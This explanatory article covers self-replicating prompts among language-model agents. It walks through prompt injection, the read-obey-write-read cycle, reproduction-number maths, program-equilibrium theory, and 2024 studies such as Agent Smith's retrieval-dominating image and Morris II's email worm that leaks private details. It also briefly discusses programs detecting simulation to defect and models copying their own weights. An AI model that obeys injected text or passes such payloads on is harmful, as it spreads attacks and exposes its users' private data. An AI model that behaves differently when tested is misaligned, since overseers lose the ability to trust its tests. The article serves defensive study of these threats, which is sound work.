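# Self-replicating prompts among language-model agents that read each other's inputs

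## How text written by one agent becomes an instruction to another

A self-replicating prompt is text that causes the AI agent reading it to pass the same text, or a working variant, on to other agents. An attack in which such a prompt spreads from agent to agent without further action by the attacker is called an agent worm, after the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. The payload of an agent worm is the text that the agents copy, including any harmful instruction in it. It can be plain English, and the agents copy it using their ordinary ability to read and write. Researchers have built self-replicating prompts in laboratories since 2024.

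### What the model receives

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop with tools, a memory and a standing task, such as managing a calendar or fixing bugs that users report. The code, prompts, tool definitions and files that turn the model into an agent are called its scaffold.

At each turn of the loop, the scaffold assembles a text, called the context, and passes it to the model. The model has no other input at that step. For an agent that handles email, the context might contain the developer's general instructions, a description of each tool, notes from memory, the owner's request and the messages the agent has just fetched from the inbox. The model continues the text. If the continuation contains a tool call, such as one to send a reply, the scaffold carries out the call,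 adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

A person would give the owner's request far more authority than a stranger's email, but the model receives both as one sequence of tokens. Scaffolds label the parts, and developers train models to prioritize the owner's instructions over anything in a fetched message. But the labels are also tokens, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey the message. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. Attackers used to slip commands into web forms, and the database would run them. Programmers solved that problem with queries that keep a slot for the user's input, because the database engine never treats the slot's contents as a command. A language model has no such slot. It only predicts the next token,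 so David C argues that it is quite possible nobody will ever fully solve the problem for language models.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model treats as an instruction. In an example from David C, a recruiter has a model score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate adds a hidden line to their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model treats that line as a command, although the recruiter meant the CV as material to judge.

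The harm depends on what the model can do. The recruiter's model can do little more than return a wrong score. An agent with access to a mailbox can send mail, and anyone who gets an instruction into its context can use that access. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer privileges gets it to use its privileges on their behalf.

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection in September 2022, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026). In the early cases, known as direct injection, the attacker was also the user and typed into a chatbot to make it break its rules. Direct injection has no obvious way to spread. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described indirect injection, in which the attacker leaves the text on a web page, in a document or in an email, and someone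 else's model picks it up while working. The attacker never directly accesses the victim's system, and one planted text can reach everyone whose model retrieves it.

Greshake and colleagues also foresaw that such text could spread through email programs whose built-in model reads incoming messages and sends outgoing ones, and through memory shared by several applications. In one test, they gave GPT-4 a mock email application with an inbox, an address book and a send function, and the model forwarded the injected message to the user's contacts. The application returned prepared content and could not reach any real system, so the test showed only that the model would forward the message. It is a reasonable inference that the message would then take over a recipient's model, but the test did not show this.

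### The four steps

Every self-replicating prompt has to get through the same cycle.

1. An agent reads the text. This means only that the scaffold places the text in the agent's context.
2. The agent obeys it, which is to say that the model treats the text as an instruction and acts accordingly.
3. The agent writes the text somewhere: in an email, a shared document, a post, or an instruction file (a stored file that a scaffold loads into the prompt at the start of each session).
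4. Another agent reads it there.

Ordinary prompt injection ends once the agent has obeyed, but a self-replicating prompt must complete the whole cycle at every hop, meaning each time the payload passes from an infected agent to a new one.

Suppose three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Chloe, are planning a summer street party, and each has an agent that reads and writes documents for them. A prankster adds a sentence to a public list of suppliers, asking any assistant that reads it to wish people sunny weather in the next document it writes and to repeat the request there. Ana asks her agent to read the list and draft a budget. The list enters the model's context, the model treats the sentence as part of its task, and the budget ends with the wish and the request. Ana sends the budget to Ben without looking at the last line. Ben's agent turns it into a shopping plan that ends the same way. When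 Chloe's agent reads the shopping plan, it encounters the request, even though it never read the list of suppliers and the prankster has done nothing since the first edit.

The chain is easy to break. Ben might delete the line. His agent might recognise that it has no reason to follow the request. Or it might keep the friendly wish but leave out the request to repeat it, in which case Chloe's agent finds only a remark about the weather and the chain ends. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of simulated assistants whose users exchange files, distinguishes in its measurements between retaining the attacker's goal and retaining enough of the copying instruction to pass it on. When the assistants had to carry the payload unaided, omission damaged the chain more than garbling did. Assistants that held the payload in memory left it out of about a third of the files they wrote at the first hop,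 and about two thirds at the next two.

An agent can also read an injected instruction long after it was written. Greshake and colleagues had a model save part of an injection to its own notes, then reset the model. It behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation. It then read the notes and went back to talking like a pirate, as the injection had instructed. The model had reinfected itself through its notes, and a second agent that shared them could have been infected too.

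Brodt and colleagues divide attacks of this general kind into seven stages, modeled on the "kill chains" that security analysts use for conventional intrusions. Reading corresponds to their stage of initial access. Writing overlaps with persistence, where the text lodges in a memory or a document store, and passing the text to another agent corresponds to lateral movement. Their scheme also includes jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something that its training leads it to refuse, but they note that an attacker can sometimes skip this stage if the injected request is for something the model would do anyway. This matters for self-replication because copying a sentence from one document into another is routine office work that a model has little reason to refuse, though it may refuse a harmful instruction that travels with the sentence.

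### When spread grows and when it dies out

A prompt that completes one hop may still go nowhere. Epidemiologists have a measure for this, the reproduction number, R. For an agent worm it is the average number of new agents that one infected agent infects when all the others are still susceptible. If sixteen agents are infected at the start, the expected number of new infections at each hop is sixteen times R, then sixteen times R squared, and so on:

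| New infections | R = 0.5 | R = 1 | R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| First hop | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Second hop | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| Third hop | 2 | 16 | 54 |
| Fourth hop | 1 | 16 | 81 |

When R is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the total number of infected agents can't exceed the starting number divided by (1 − R). An outbreak that starts with 16 agents ends at about 32 in total if R is 0.5, and about 160 if R is 0.9, so a worm that is bound to die out can still do a fair amount of damage first. When R is above 1, each round is larger than the last until the worm begins to run out of uninfected agents. If agents meet at random and R is 1.5, the rounds stop growing once a third of the agents are infected, because too many of an infected agent's contacts are then already infected.

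R can be calculated from the four steps. Suppose an infected agent writes six documents before someone cleans it up, half of them carry the payload, each of those three reaches one uninfected agent, and half of the readers obey. Then R is 3 × 0.5, or 1.5. If better training lowers the share that obey from 50 to 30 percent, R falls to 0.9 and the worm dies out, although nearly a third of the attempts still succeed. So a defence that protects a single agent poorly can be enough to protect a population. But if each document then reaches two uninfected agents instead of one, R rises to 1.8, even though the share that obey is still 30 percent.

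*Share-Borne AI Virus* has measured values. In simulations with 30 assistants, each assistant infected early on infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, and the figure dropped below 1 later, as uninfected assistants ran out. Those runs had help: the infected assistants sent their files through a server that the attacker ran, and the server put a clean copy of the payload back in at every hop. The numbers therefore do not carry over to a prompt that has to survive on its own. (The study also counts the infection of the first assistant by the attacker's own document as a hop, so its chains come out one hop longer than they would by the definition above.)

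R is an average, and it hides wide variation between agents. In those runs, about 53 percent of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the busiest fifth accounted for 69 percent of the transmissions. When transmission is this uneven, a worm with R above 1 can easily die out if it starts from a single agent, but the same worm can spread widely if it lands early in a file that many people open. R also doesn't measure speed. Each hop requires one agent to write something and another to read it, which may take seconds in a group chat and weeks for a quarterly report.

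### Two other things that go by the name of AI worm

Newspapers and researchers use "AI worm" for at least two other threats.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built malware that uses a language model to break into computers. The program finds weaknesses in each machine it encounters, works out an attack using a model running on hardware it has already taken over, and installs a copy of itself. On an isolated test network of 33 machines, it copied itself to about 62 percent of them on average.

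The other is a model that copies its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, onto new machines. Anthropic published a report on this prospect on 12 October 2026, and CBS News used the familiar label in *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. Anthropic's demonstration was narrower. As Tom's Hardware explains in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, a very large model running on a server elsewhere installed a much smaller one on a series of emulated Android devices. Michael Bailey, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the framing was "somewhat of a misnomer". Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes something closer to a worm, with agents that broke into a machine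 and set up a working copy of a model there, along with their own scaffold and prompt.

In Palisade's experiment, a prompt travelled as a file that an intruder installed, so no agent at the other end had to read it and be persuaded to follow it. Both kinds of malware depend on a weakness in a machine, such as an unpatched program, a leaked password or an open port, and the machine need not have any AI on it beforehand. An agent worm gets in when an agent reads what its owner has asked it to read, so patching the machine does not help.

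Agents that act for different owners can't be sure that the other will keep its side of a bargain, so some researchers propose that they read each other's prompts, or their whole scaffolds, before deciding whether to cooperate. The idea has roots in the theory of program equilibrium, where programs choose their moves after reading each other's source code. An agent would then have good reason to study a stranger's text closely, and reading is the first of the four steps. In the simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, reading infected text was also the scarce step. Assistants that read an infected file took up the attacker's goal in 69 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model, but only 18 to 55 percent of the files that clean assistants read were infected. Mutual inspection would create new occasions for reading. Whether it would open a further path for self-replicating prompts depends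 on whether an agent can examine a partner's prompt without obeying it, and on whether anything in that prompt then gets into what the agent writes or shows to its next partner.

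## Before 2024: programs that read each other and programs that copy themselves

Decades before language-model agents existed, researchers in two fields were studying programs that can refer to their own text. Game theorists studied whether such programs could cooperate with unfamiliar programs, while security researchers studied how far they could spread. Both lines of work rest on a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938.

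### The prisoner's dilemma, played by programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or to defect without seeing what the other chooses. Their points depend on both choices:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3 each | Row 0, Column 5 |
| Row defects | Row 5, Column 0 | 1 each |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 points by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row scores more by defecting either way, and so does Column. Two players who both reason correctly therefore end up with 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Players can punish a defection in a later round only if they play more than once.

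Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament for computer programs in which each program receives its opponent's text before it moves. Although defecting scores higher whatever the opponent does, Howard described a program that uses this text to beat constant defection. It is a clique program, meaning that it cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

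Suppose five clique programs and five programs that always defect enter the tournament, and each program plays every other program once. Each defector plays nine games at 1 point each and finishes with 9. Each clique program gets 1 point from each of the five defectors and 3 from each of the other four clique programs, and finishes with 17. Howard used slightly different payoffs, which gave 9 and 13. As his paper was going to press, Howard learned that R. Preston McAfee had reached the same result independently in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*.

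Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the idea its name and a general theory. He started from an observation of John von Neumann's, that a computer program is both a set of instructions to run and a file that other programs can read. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs, each able to read the other's source, such that neither player gains by submitting a different program. Two clique programs meet this definition:

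1. If both players submit the clique program, each program finds that the two texts match. Both cooperate, and each player gets 3.
2. Suppose Row submits some other program instead. Column's program finds a difference and defects.
3. Row's new program can now defect, for 1 point, or cooperate, for none. Either is worse than 3.
4. The game is symmetric, so Column can't gain by switching either.

Row cannot get 5 points, because Column's program never cooperates with a program whose text differs from its own.

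Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because a player who switches to anything else still faces a defector and gets at most 1 point. Visible source code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. It also allows unfair deals. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome of a game in which each player gets at least what they could secure if everyone else tried to keep their score as low as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1 point, so Column could be held to a deal in which Column always cooperates and Row cooperates only half the time. Row then averages 4 points and Column 1.5. Longer clique programs enforce such deals. Each contains the agreed moves and a punishment for every player, and it punishes any player whose program text differs from its own.

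### One changed character

Suppose Row and Column both submit clique programs, but Column's has an extra space in one line. Each program compares the two texts, finds a difference and defects. Each player gets 1 point, although both wanted to cooperate and their programs use the same rule for when to cooperate.

Howard noted this problem in 1988, writing that extra spaces would split a population into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. Critch (2016) makes the same point in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, using an added comment, which doesn't affect what the program does. The players have to agree beforehand on one exact text, and anyone who wants to join them has to copy it character for character.

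Howard suggested that programs could compare only the part of their code that plays this game. Two programs could then cooperate even if the rest of their code differed, but that part would have to match exactly. A programmer could also give a program a list of program texts to cooperate with. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that someone then has to decide in advance which programs belong on the list, and the program still can't work out whether a newcomer would cooperate.

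### Reading by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that judges its opponent by what the opponent would do. Their simplest example, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, in which statements about programs can be encoded as statements about numbers.

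No opponent can exploit FairBot. To get 5 points from it, an opponent would have to defect after FairBot had proved that the opponent would cooperate, and that can't happen if the axioms prove only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. This outcome is not obvious, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so they might seem to wait for each other forever and both defect.

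1. If P has a proof, then each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. So "if P has a proof, then P" holds.
2. Step 1 used nothing except FairBot's own source code, so Peano arithmetic can carry out the same reasoning. It proves the sentence "if P has a proof, then P".
3. Löb's theorem states that whenever Peano arithmetic proves a sentence of that form, it also proves P itself.
4. So there is a proof of P. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

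Step 3 is surprising because Peano arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P" only when it can already prove P. Since its proofs are supposed to be reliable, one might expect it to prove this for every P. If FairBot's rule were reversed, so that the program defected on finding a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperated, the same four steps would show that two copies of it defect.

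A player facing FairBot can never get 5, so the most it can get is 3, which makes two FairBots an equilibrium. FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself whose source code has an extra space, and even with versions written in other programming languages, provided their formal systems have enough in common.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 points when defecting would earn 5. Its designers considered this a weakness and wrote a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against a program that always cooperates.

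The larger difficulty is the amount of computation it takes. A practical FairBot has to stop searching at some maximum proof length, and the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with that length. Versions of Löb's theorem exist for bounded proofs, including the one in Critch's paper, but Barasz and colleagues concede that their programs are often very far from efficient. The method also works only if something can be proved about the opponent, which is possible for a short program with a clear rule but probably not for an opponent whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers.

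### Reading by simulation

An easier way to find out what a program will do is to run it. Row's program could run Column's program, with the text of Row's program as input, to see its move. But if Column's program does the same, it will run Row's program, which will run Column's again, and so on, so neither will ever produce a move.

Howard considered limiting how many steps each program simulates and having it defect if it reaches the limit without an answer. A program with a high limit can then predict one with a low limit. But two programs with the same limit both defect, because simulating a program that is itself running a simulation takes more steps than the limit allows.

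Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simpler solution. His program cooperates immediately with some small probability, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and makes the same move. Suppose both players use this program, and each run starts by rolling a twenty-sided die. On a 1, it cooperates at once. On any other number, it runs the other program, which rolls its own die, and so on. Eventually a roll comes up 1. That run returns "cooperate", and each earlier run returns the same move, so both players cooperate.

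Each run starts 0.95 further runs on average, so the chain dies out after an average total of 1 / (1 − 0.95), or 20 runs, just as an agent worm with an R of 0.95 would die out. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain why the method fails with more than two players. In a three-player game, each program has to simulate two others, so each run starts 1.9 further runs on average, and the number of simulations can grow without end.

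With two players, the equilibrium is robust. A program that always defects gets 5 points one time in twenty and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.2, while cooperating would have earned it 3. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either, as long as the chance of immediate cooperation is below one third. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. His program instead copies the opponent's move in a simulated run. The two programs can have different text, and neither has to prove anything.

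### How a program gets hold of its own text

All of these programs refer to themselves. A clique program compares the opponent's text with its own, and Oesterheld's program passes its own text to the program it simulates. In Tennenholtz's setting, the shared computer supplies the texts of all the programs. Without such a computer, a program seems to have no way to get its own text. It can't simply contain a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

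Howard avoided this problem with a 37-line BASIC program. The first eighteen lines are instructions, the next eighteen store the same lines as data, and the last line marks the end. The program compares its stored lines with the instructions in the opponent's listing. It then puts the word DATA in front of each stored line and compares the results with the opponent's stored lines. One stored text is enough to check both halves, so it doesn't need to contain another copy of itself.

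Replacing "compare" with "print" in Howard's instructions would make the program print its own listing, which programmers call a quine. Replacing it with "write into another file" would make the program copy itself.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that if a program could do a task when given its own text, some program can do the same task on its own text without being given that text.

Textbooks often state the theorem in another form, which *Foundations of Complexity Lesson 7* (2002), from a blog on computational complexity, illustrates with an "ultimate computer virus" meant to change the behaviour of every program it attacks. No matter how the virus rewrites programs, at least one will behave exactly as before. For example, if the virus adds one to every answer, a program that never finishes is unaffected because it never gives an answer.

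The theorem yields self-reference when the rewriting turns any program x into a program that performs a chosen task on the text of x. Some program e then behaves exactly like its rewritten version, which performs the task on the text of e, so e performs the task on its own text. If the task is to compare that text with an opponent's, e is a clique program, and if the task is to write it into other files, e copies itself.

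### Computer viruses

Fred Cohen thought of his first computer virus on 3 November 1983, as an experiment for a weekly seminar on computer security. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a possibly changed copy of itself. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (1984) reports that he ran his tests with the knowledge and consent of the systems' administrators. He avoided relying on programming errors because he wanted to show that the weakness lay in the security policies themselves. An infected program runs with the permissions of the person who runs it, so it can alter any file that person is allowed to alter. An agent worm similarly relies on an agent's ordinary permission to send messages and edit documents.

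Leonard Adleman, who had suggested the name "virus" to Cohen, set out a mathematical theory in *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses* (1988). He treated a virus as a function that takes any program and returns an infected version of it. Depending on the circumstances, the infected program may do damage, infect something else or behave like the original. In *On abstract computer virology from a recursion-theoretic perspective* (2006), Bonfante, Kaczmarek and Marion rebuilt the theory on Kleene's theorem and recovered Adleman's definition within it.

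Cohen also argued, in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), that no program can detect every virus. This argument depends on self-reference too. Suppose that a detector correctly sorts all programs into viruses and harmless programs. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on its own text, infects other programs if the detector declares it harmless, and does nothing if the detector declares it a virus. The detector would be wrong either way, so no such detector can exist.

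The argument rules out a detector that is right about every program, but not a cautious one that approves only programs it can prove harmless and so rejects some harmless ones. FairBot treats its opponents the same way. It can't predict what every opponent will do, so it defects unless it can prove that the opponent will cooperate, and it sometimes defects against a program that would have cooperated.

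A program that copies itself has to get its own text, either from the computer's memory or by Howard's method. A self-replicating prompt needs neither, because its text is already in the context of the model that reads it.

### Reading without obeying

A clique program never follows instructions in the text it reads. If an opponent's text contains a line ordering every reader to cooperate, the clique program compares that line with its own text, character by character, finds a difference and defects. The opponent's text can affect the result only by matching or failing to match. In Tennenholtz's formal language, a program also ends by choosing a move and cannot produce any other output. So only reading, the first of the four steps that a self-replicating prompt has to complete, takes place.

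Reading by proof has the same property, though it examines the text's meaning much more closely. FairBot may trace the opponent's instructions one at a time to establish what they would do, but it only reasons about them and doesn't carry them out, so proving that a program would delete a file doesn't delete the file. An opponent that is hard to analyse can, at worst, make FairBot run out of time and defect.

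These guarantees apply to the programs as their designers define them. A real comparison program might have a bug that lets a specially prepared file take control of it. Programmers can find and fix such a bug without stopping the program from doing its job, because comparing texts doesn't require following instructions in them.

Simulation is different because it carries out the opponent's instructions. A virus spreads the same way, when someone runs an infected program. A program that simulated unknown opponents on an ordinary computer, where they could reach its files, would risk infection. This can't happen in the theory, which assumes a good deal of isolation by treating a program as a rule that takes in a text and returns a move.

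The simulated program must not be able to change anything outside the simulation. If it defects, the simulator must receive that result as information, without it counting as a move in the real game. The program must have no access to the simulator's code or memory, or it could rewrite the simulator. It must also have no network connection, since a virus that could send messages from inside the simulation could spread without escaping it. Something must also stop the program if it would otherwise run forever.

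A simulated program must also be unable to detect the simulation. Otherwise it could cooperate when tested and defect in the real game, and its owner would collect 5 points while the simulator got nothing. The theory rules this out by assuming that the program receives the same input in both cases. On a real computer, though, the program might detect that the clock was running oddly or that a website it normally reaches was missing.

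Even if the simulation were perfectly isolated, Oesterheld's program would still copy the move it produces, so the opponent's code determines that move. This is harmless in the prisoner's dilemma because the move can only be "cooperate" or "defect", which is too short to contain a copy of a program. But when language models bargain with each other, a move may be a paragraph, and a program that copied its opponent's paragraph would also copy any instructions in it.

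## 2024: the first prompts that copied themselves between agents

In 2024, three groups of researchers built attacks that spread from one language-model agent to another with no further help from the attacker. Agent Smith, from February, is an altered image; Morris II, from March, is an email; and Prompt Infection, from October, is a piece of text in a document. The researchers tested all three in simulations or on software they had written themselves, using models that newer ones have since replaced, so the success rates are now only of historical interest. The designs are still relevant because they differ in what makes the copy. Agent Smith relies on the way agents store images, Prompt Infection relies on the model to write the text out again, and Morris II relies on both storage and the model repeating the text.

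### An image that albums pass on

In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated agents that chatted in pairs about pictures. Each agent ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images as well as text, and had an invented character, a record of its last three exchanges and an album of ten images. In every round, the simulation randomly split the agents into questioners and answerers, paired each questioner with an answerer and took each pair through four steps.

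1. The questioner writes a short plan for which picture to discuss.
2. A retrieval program compares the plan with the pictures in the questioner's album and picks the closest match.
3. The questioner asks something about that picture, and the answerer replies.
4. The simulation saves the picture in the answerer's album and deletes the oldest one there if the album is full.

The last step copies every picture that anyone discusses. An image can therefore spread without any instruction to copy itself, as long as the retrieval program keeps selecting it. Gu and colleagues adjusted the pixels of an ordinary artwork until the program selected it regardless of the plan and the model responded to it with a particular harmful sentence. They calculated the adjustments using the agents' own models and 512 records of earlier chats. Some versions changed only a thin border, and others changed the whole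 picture too slightly for a person to notice.

Gu and colleagues then put the image into the album of one agent out of 256. The share of agents that had produced the harmful sentence at least once was 23 percent after 8 rounds, 94 percent after 16, and above 99 percent after 24. More varied conversations slowed the spread a little, to between 88 and 92 percent after 16 rounds. The image also infected a population in which half the agents ran on a different model, once the researchers had adjusted it to work on both. An attacker who jailbroke one new agent per round would have reached only an eighth of the population in 32 rounds. A text prompt that urged agents to spread harmful content infected none of them.

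The best-known result is the simulation with a million agents, nearly all of which produced the harmful sentence before round 32. To save computing time, Gu and colleagues put the image into 1,024 albums at the start. Their abstract gives the impression that the outbreak began with one agent, and later summaries, such as the one in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), describe it that way. The runs that began with a single agent had populations of 256 and 1,024. By the researchers' formula, starting the million-agent simulation with one agent would have added only about 14 rounds if every transmission succeeded.

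Some images with thinner borders failed. In the three failures that Gu and colleagues examined, the image kept spreading from album to album at a high rate even after the agents holding it stopped producing the exact sentence the attacker wanted. Some agents produced something close to it, and others added irrelevant text.

It is debatable whether Agent Smith is a self-replicating prompt. Lee and Tiwari (2024) write in *Prompt Infection* that it "does not incorporate self-replication". The image contains no request to copy it, and the model never reproduces it. But the image does cause its own copying, because the attacker designed it so that every search of the album would return it.

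### When the image spreads and when it dies out

Gu and colleagues described the spread with an equation. It uses these quantities:

- c is the share of agents that carry the image.
- β (beta) is the chance that a questioner who carries the image passes it to an answerer who doesn't.
- γ (gamma) is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round, for example because newer pictures push it out of the album.
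- α (alpha) is the chance that a carrier shows symptoms in a given round, meaning that it produces the harmful sentence. The share of agents that misbehave is then α × c.

The equation gives the change in c from one round to the next:

change in c = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

It follows from the rules of the simulation.

1. A population of N agents holds N/2 chats per round.
2. A chat can create a new carrier only if the questioner has the image and the answerer doesn't. When agents meet at random, the probability of this is c(1 − c).
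3. The image then gets across with probability β, so a round creates βc(1 − c) × N/2 new carriers on average. As a share of all N agents, that is βc(1 − c)/2.
4. In the same round, a fraction γ of the existing carriers lose the image, which removes a share γc.

To find the threshold, take c outside a bracket:

change in c = c × (β/2 − γ − βc/2)

If β is at most 2γ, the bracket is negative for every c above zero, and the image dies out however many agents carry it at the start. If β is greater than 2γ, the bracket is positive while c is small, so the image spreads until the bracket reaches zero at c = 1 − 2γ/β.

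The condition β > 2γ is equivalent to a reproduction number above 1. A carrier acts as questioner in half of the rounds and keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average, so it infects about β/(2γ) agents while few others are infected.

Gu and colleagues illustrate the equation with α = 0.95, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. R is then 0.8/0.2, or 4. The share of carriers levels off at 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75 percent, and the share that misbehaves at 0.95 × 75, or about 71 percent. In a population of a million with one carrier at the start, the equation gives these numbers:

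| Round | Agents carrying the image |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 190 |
| 30 | 2,600 |
| 40 | 35,000 |
| 50 | 324,000 |
| 60 | 714,000 |

The number of carriers multiplies by about 14 every ten rounds until the agents without the image start to run out. The size of the population therefore makes little difference to the time an outbreak takes. With a billion agents instead of a million, the image would need only about 26 more rounds to reach half of them. (Gu and colleagues' own formula for the number of rounds treats time as continuous, which gives slightly shorter times, about 23 rounds in this case.)

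With the same numbers, a filter would have to stop three quarters of transmissions, bringing β down to 0.2, for the outbreak to die out. The outbreak would also die out if agents lost the image four times as fast. If a filter only halved β to 0.4, R would fall to 2 and half the agents would still end up carrying the image.

One way to make agents lose the image faster is to shrink their albums. An agent adds a picture to its album only when it answers, which happens about as often as it asks. If the album holds two pictures, a new carrier can show the image about twice before losing it, so R is at most about 2. In a typical comparison by Gu and colleagues, smaller albums cut the share of agents misbehaving in round 16 from 78 to 54 percent, but the share still reached 90 percent by about round 23. With an R of 2, the equation gives a ceiling of 50 percent. That ceiling is probably too low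 because the equation treats γ as fixed. Once most agents carry the image, they keep sending each other fresh copies, so an agent that would have lost the image receives it again.

Flipping, resizing and compressing the pictures worked no better as defences. These changes made the outbreak less steady, but a stronger image that the researchers prepared with them in mind still infected roughly 90 percent of the agents. The researchers left the design of a practical defence that meets the threshold as an open question.

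### An email that needs both storage and model

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built Morris II, a worm designed to spread among email assistants. It is named after the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988. (This is Stav Cohen, not the Fred Cohen who experimented with viruses in 1983.) Guan and colleagues call it RAGworm, after retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the technique it exploits.

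In retrieval-augmented generation, the scaffold searches a store of documents for material related to the current task and adds what it finds to the context. For an email assistant, the store is the owner's past correspondence. A program converts each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages on similar subjects have similar lists. When the owner writes an email, the program fetches the messages whose embeddings are closest to that of the subject line, the draft or the email being answered.

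Morris II spreads through such assistants as follows.

1. The attacker sends an email that contains the payload. The assistant adds the email to its store automatically, as it does with all mail.
2. Later, the owner asks for help with another email. The retrieval program judges the attacker's message relevant and puts it into the context.
3. The model obeys. It writes a normal email, then adds the payload and a list of private details from the other messages in the context.
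4. The owner sends the email, and the recipient's assistant stores it.

Retrieval does part of the copying here. The store keeps the payload unaltered, and the model receives an exact copy each time the search finds it. The payload can therefore take effect whenever the infected assistant's owner writes an email, even if the model didn't act on it the last time. But the payload only gets into an outgoing message if the model writes it out again, word for word.

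The payload can change what the email contains but not who receives it, because the scaffold fills in the address. So the private details go to the owner's correspondents rather than to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the purpose of such an attack as causing embarrassment or spreading spam and propaganda.

The first version of *Here Comes The AI Worm* also included a worm carried by an image attachment. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI worm infects users via AI-enabled email clients*, the researchers targeted Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA at that stage. The January 2025 version, which covers only text, has the fullest measurements. Cohen and colleagues took 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails researchers often use as test data. They planted the worm in each employee's store of emails and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash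 write 3,000 emails, a third from a subject line, a third by expanding a draft and a third as replies.

An attack counted as a success only if the search found the worm, the model copied the payload exactly and at least one private detail leaked. With 20 stored emails in the context, the attack succeeded in about 20 percent of replies and expanded drafts. It succeeded less often when the model wrote from a subject line alone, because the search found the worm less often.

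If an infected assistant writes ten emails to uninfected ones before someone cleans it up, and each email has a 20 percent chance of carrying the worm, it passes the worm to two others on average, so R is 2. The 20 percent is a low estimate of how often the worm is copied, since a slightly altered payload might still work. But the calculation assumes that owners send what the assistant writes. The payload and the list of private details are visible at the end of the email, so an owner who reads that far would probably delete them.

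The harmless text around the payload made a good deal of difference to whether the search found the worm. Cohen and colleagues tried five openings with a search that returned 70 percent of the mailbox. The search found the worm 77 percent of the time when it opened with an encyclopedia's description of Enron, but only 20 percent of the time when it opened with congratulations. The rate also depended on the embedding program. When the search returned slightly less of the mailbox, the rate was 57 percent with one of Google's programs and 35 percent with a competing program that produces lists of the same length.

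### How long the email survives

A payload can deteriorate each time a model copies it. To measure this, Cohen and colleagues passed the worm through chains of 20 employees, with each assistant working from the email the previous one had written. They placed the worm in the context every time, so the results don't measure whether the assistants' search would have retrieved it.

Up to about the eleventh hop, more than 90 percent of the emails contained both the payload and leaked details, whether the context held 10 emails or 100. The rate then fell to between 40 and 80 percent by the twentieth hop, depending on the size of the context. With 10 emails in the context, the rate stayed at around 100 percent throughout for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64 percent by the twentieth hop for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

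An exact copy of the prompt could survive many hops in 2024 if the search found it each time. In ordinary use the search would often miss it, so an unbranched chain of 20 assistants would almost certainly break. A worm can still spread if each assistant writes enough emails to start several chains.

A larger context made the leaked information less reliable. Cohen and colleagues tested this by having the worm collect only email addresses. About a quarter of the addresses in the output were wrong when the context held 10 emails, and more than a third were wrong when it held 100. Gemini often made up an address from a person's name.

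*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) qualifies the claim that Morris II is a "zero-click" worm. The recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link, but the email program must still store, retrieve and process the message automatically. Cohen and colleagues tested an assistant they had built themselves and avoided commercial products so as not to release a worm. Their results show that such a worm was feasible but don't show that one had spread through real mailboxes.

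### A detector that looks for copied text

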